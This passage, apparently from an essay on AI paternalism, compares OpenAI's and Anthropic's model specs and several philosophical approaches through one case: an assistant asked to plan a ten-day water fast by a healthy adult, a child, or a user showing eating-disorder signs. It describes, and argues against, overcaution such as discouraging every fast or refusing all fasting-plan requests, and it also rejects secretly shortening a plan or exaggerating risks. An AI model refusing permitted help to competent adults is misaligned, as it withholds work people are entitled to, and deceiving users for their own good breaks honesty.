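OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists among its goals models that "empower developers and users" and do not cause them serious harm. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes helping users make their own best decisions without steering them with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason close to Nussbaum's. If OpenAI's models decided which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone.

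In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within firm limits, and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of it.

Anthropic and OpenAI now take quite similar positions. Both want their models to defer to adults about their own lives and to care how those lives go. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement of a person's long-term good, while OpenAI relies more on what the person has asked for. OpenAI's approach is therefore safer for someone who abstains for reasons that seem strange, but Anthropic's protects better when a user's request does not reflect what she values.

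### Planning a long fast

Suppose that a user asks an assistant to plan a ten-day fast, on water alone, before a religious festival. This is dangerous even for healthy people. Someone who has eaten almost nothing for more than five days can become seriously ill when she starts to eat again, because the levels of minerals in her blood may fall suddenly. The approaches would probably lead to these responses:

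| Approach | Healthy adult | Child | Adult with signs of an eating disorder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| London and Heidari | Explain the risks, then help her plan | No answer, because the model covers competent adults | Help only if the fast reflects her considered values |
| Maximising future options | Discourage the fast | Discourage the fast | Discourage the fast |
| Training for flourishing | Help, and challenge her reasons if she has chosen a coach | Suggest a gentler observance | Steer her towards treatment |
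| Anthropic and OpenAI | Warn her, then respect her decision | Take more care once there are clear signs of the user's age | Put her safety first |

The healthy adult is the easiest case. A good assistant would tell her plainly about the danger of the fast, suggest she see a doctor first, and help her decide in advance which symptoms would make her stop. It would also explain how to start eating again safely. If it secretly planned a shorter fast or exaggerated the risks, it would be deceiving her for her own good. It should not ask her to defend her religion, since she did not ask for a debate about it.

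A child needs food more than she needs the option of a ten-day fast, so the assistant should not write her a plan for one. It can still take her faith seriously by suggesting she give up sweets or asking whether her parents would let her fast for part of a day. If she says an adult is making her fast, the assistant should help her find someone else to tell. But a chatbot often does not know a user's age, and a wrong guess could deny an adult the plan or give it to a child.

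The third user mentions a target weight, wants to hide the fast from her family, and says she feels disgusted after meals. She may also be devout. The historian Rudolph Bell argued in *Holy Anorexia* (1985) that Catherine of Siena and other Italian saints who starved themselves resembled modern anorexics, while Caroline Walker Bynum, in *Holy Feast and Holy Fast* (1987), thought this missed what food meant to medieval women. Scholars disagree even about saints whose lives are well documented, so an assistant cannot tell from a few messages whether the user's fast reflects religious devotion, an eating disorder, or both.

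An AI assistant asked for a fasting plan does not need to be sure whether the woman asking is devout or ill. Like an official who is unsure whether a choice is voluntary, it can step in on weaker evidence when the possible harm is large and the wrong of interfering is small. Declining to write the plan does a devout woman only a small wrong, because she can still fast without it, whereas the harm to an ill woman could be fatal. A modest suspicion is therefore enough for the assistant to decline, kindly explain its concern, and suggest a doctor or a helpline. Reporting her to her family or the authorities would be a much greater wrong if she were well, so it would need much stronger evidence.

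An AI assistant should not treat every long fast as a symptom of illness. If it refused all requests for a fasting plan, it would withhold the plan from some people who are ill, but healthy believers would look for one elsewhere and might not learn how to start eating again safely.
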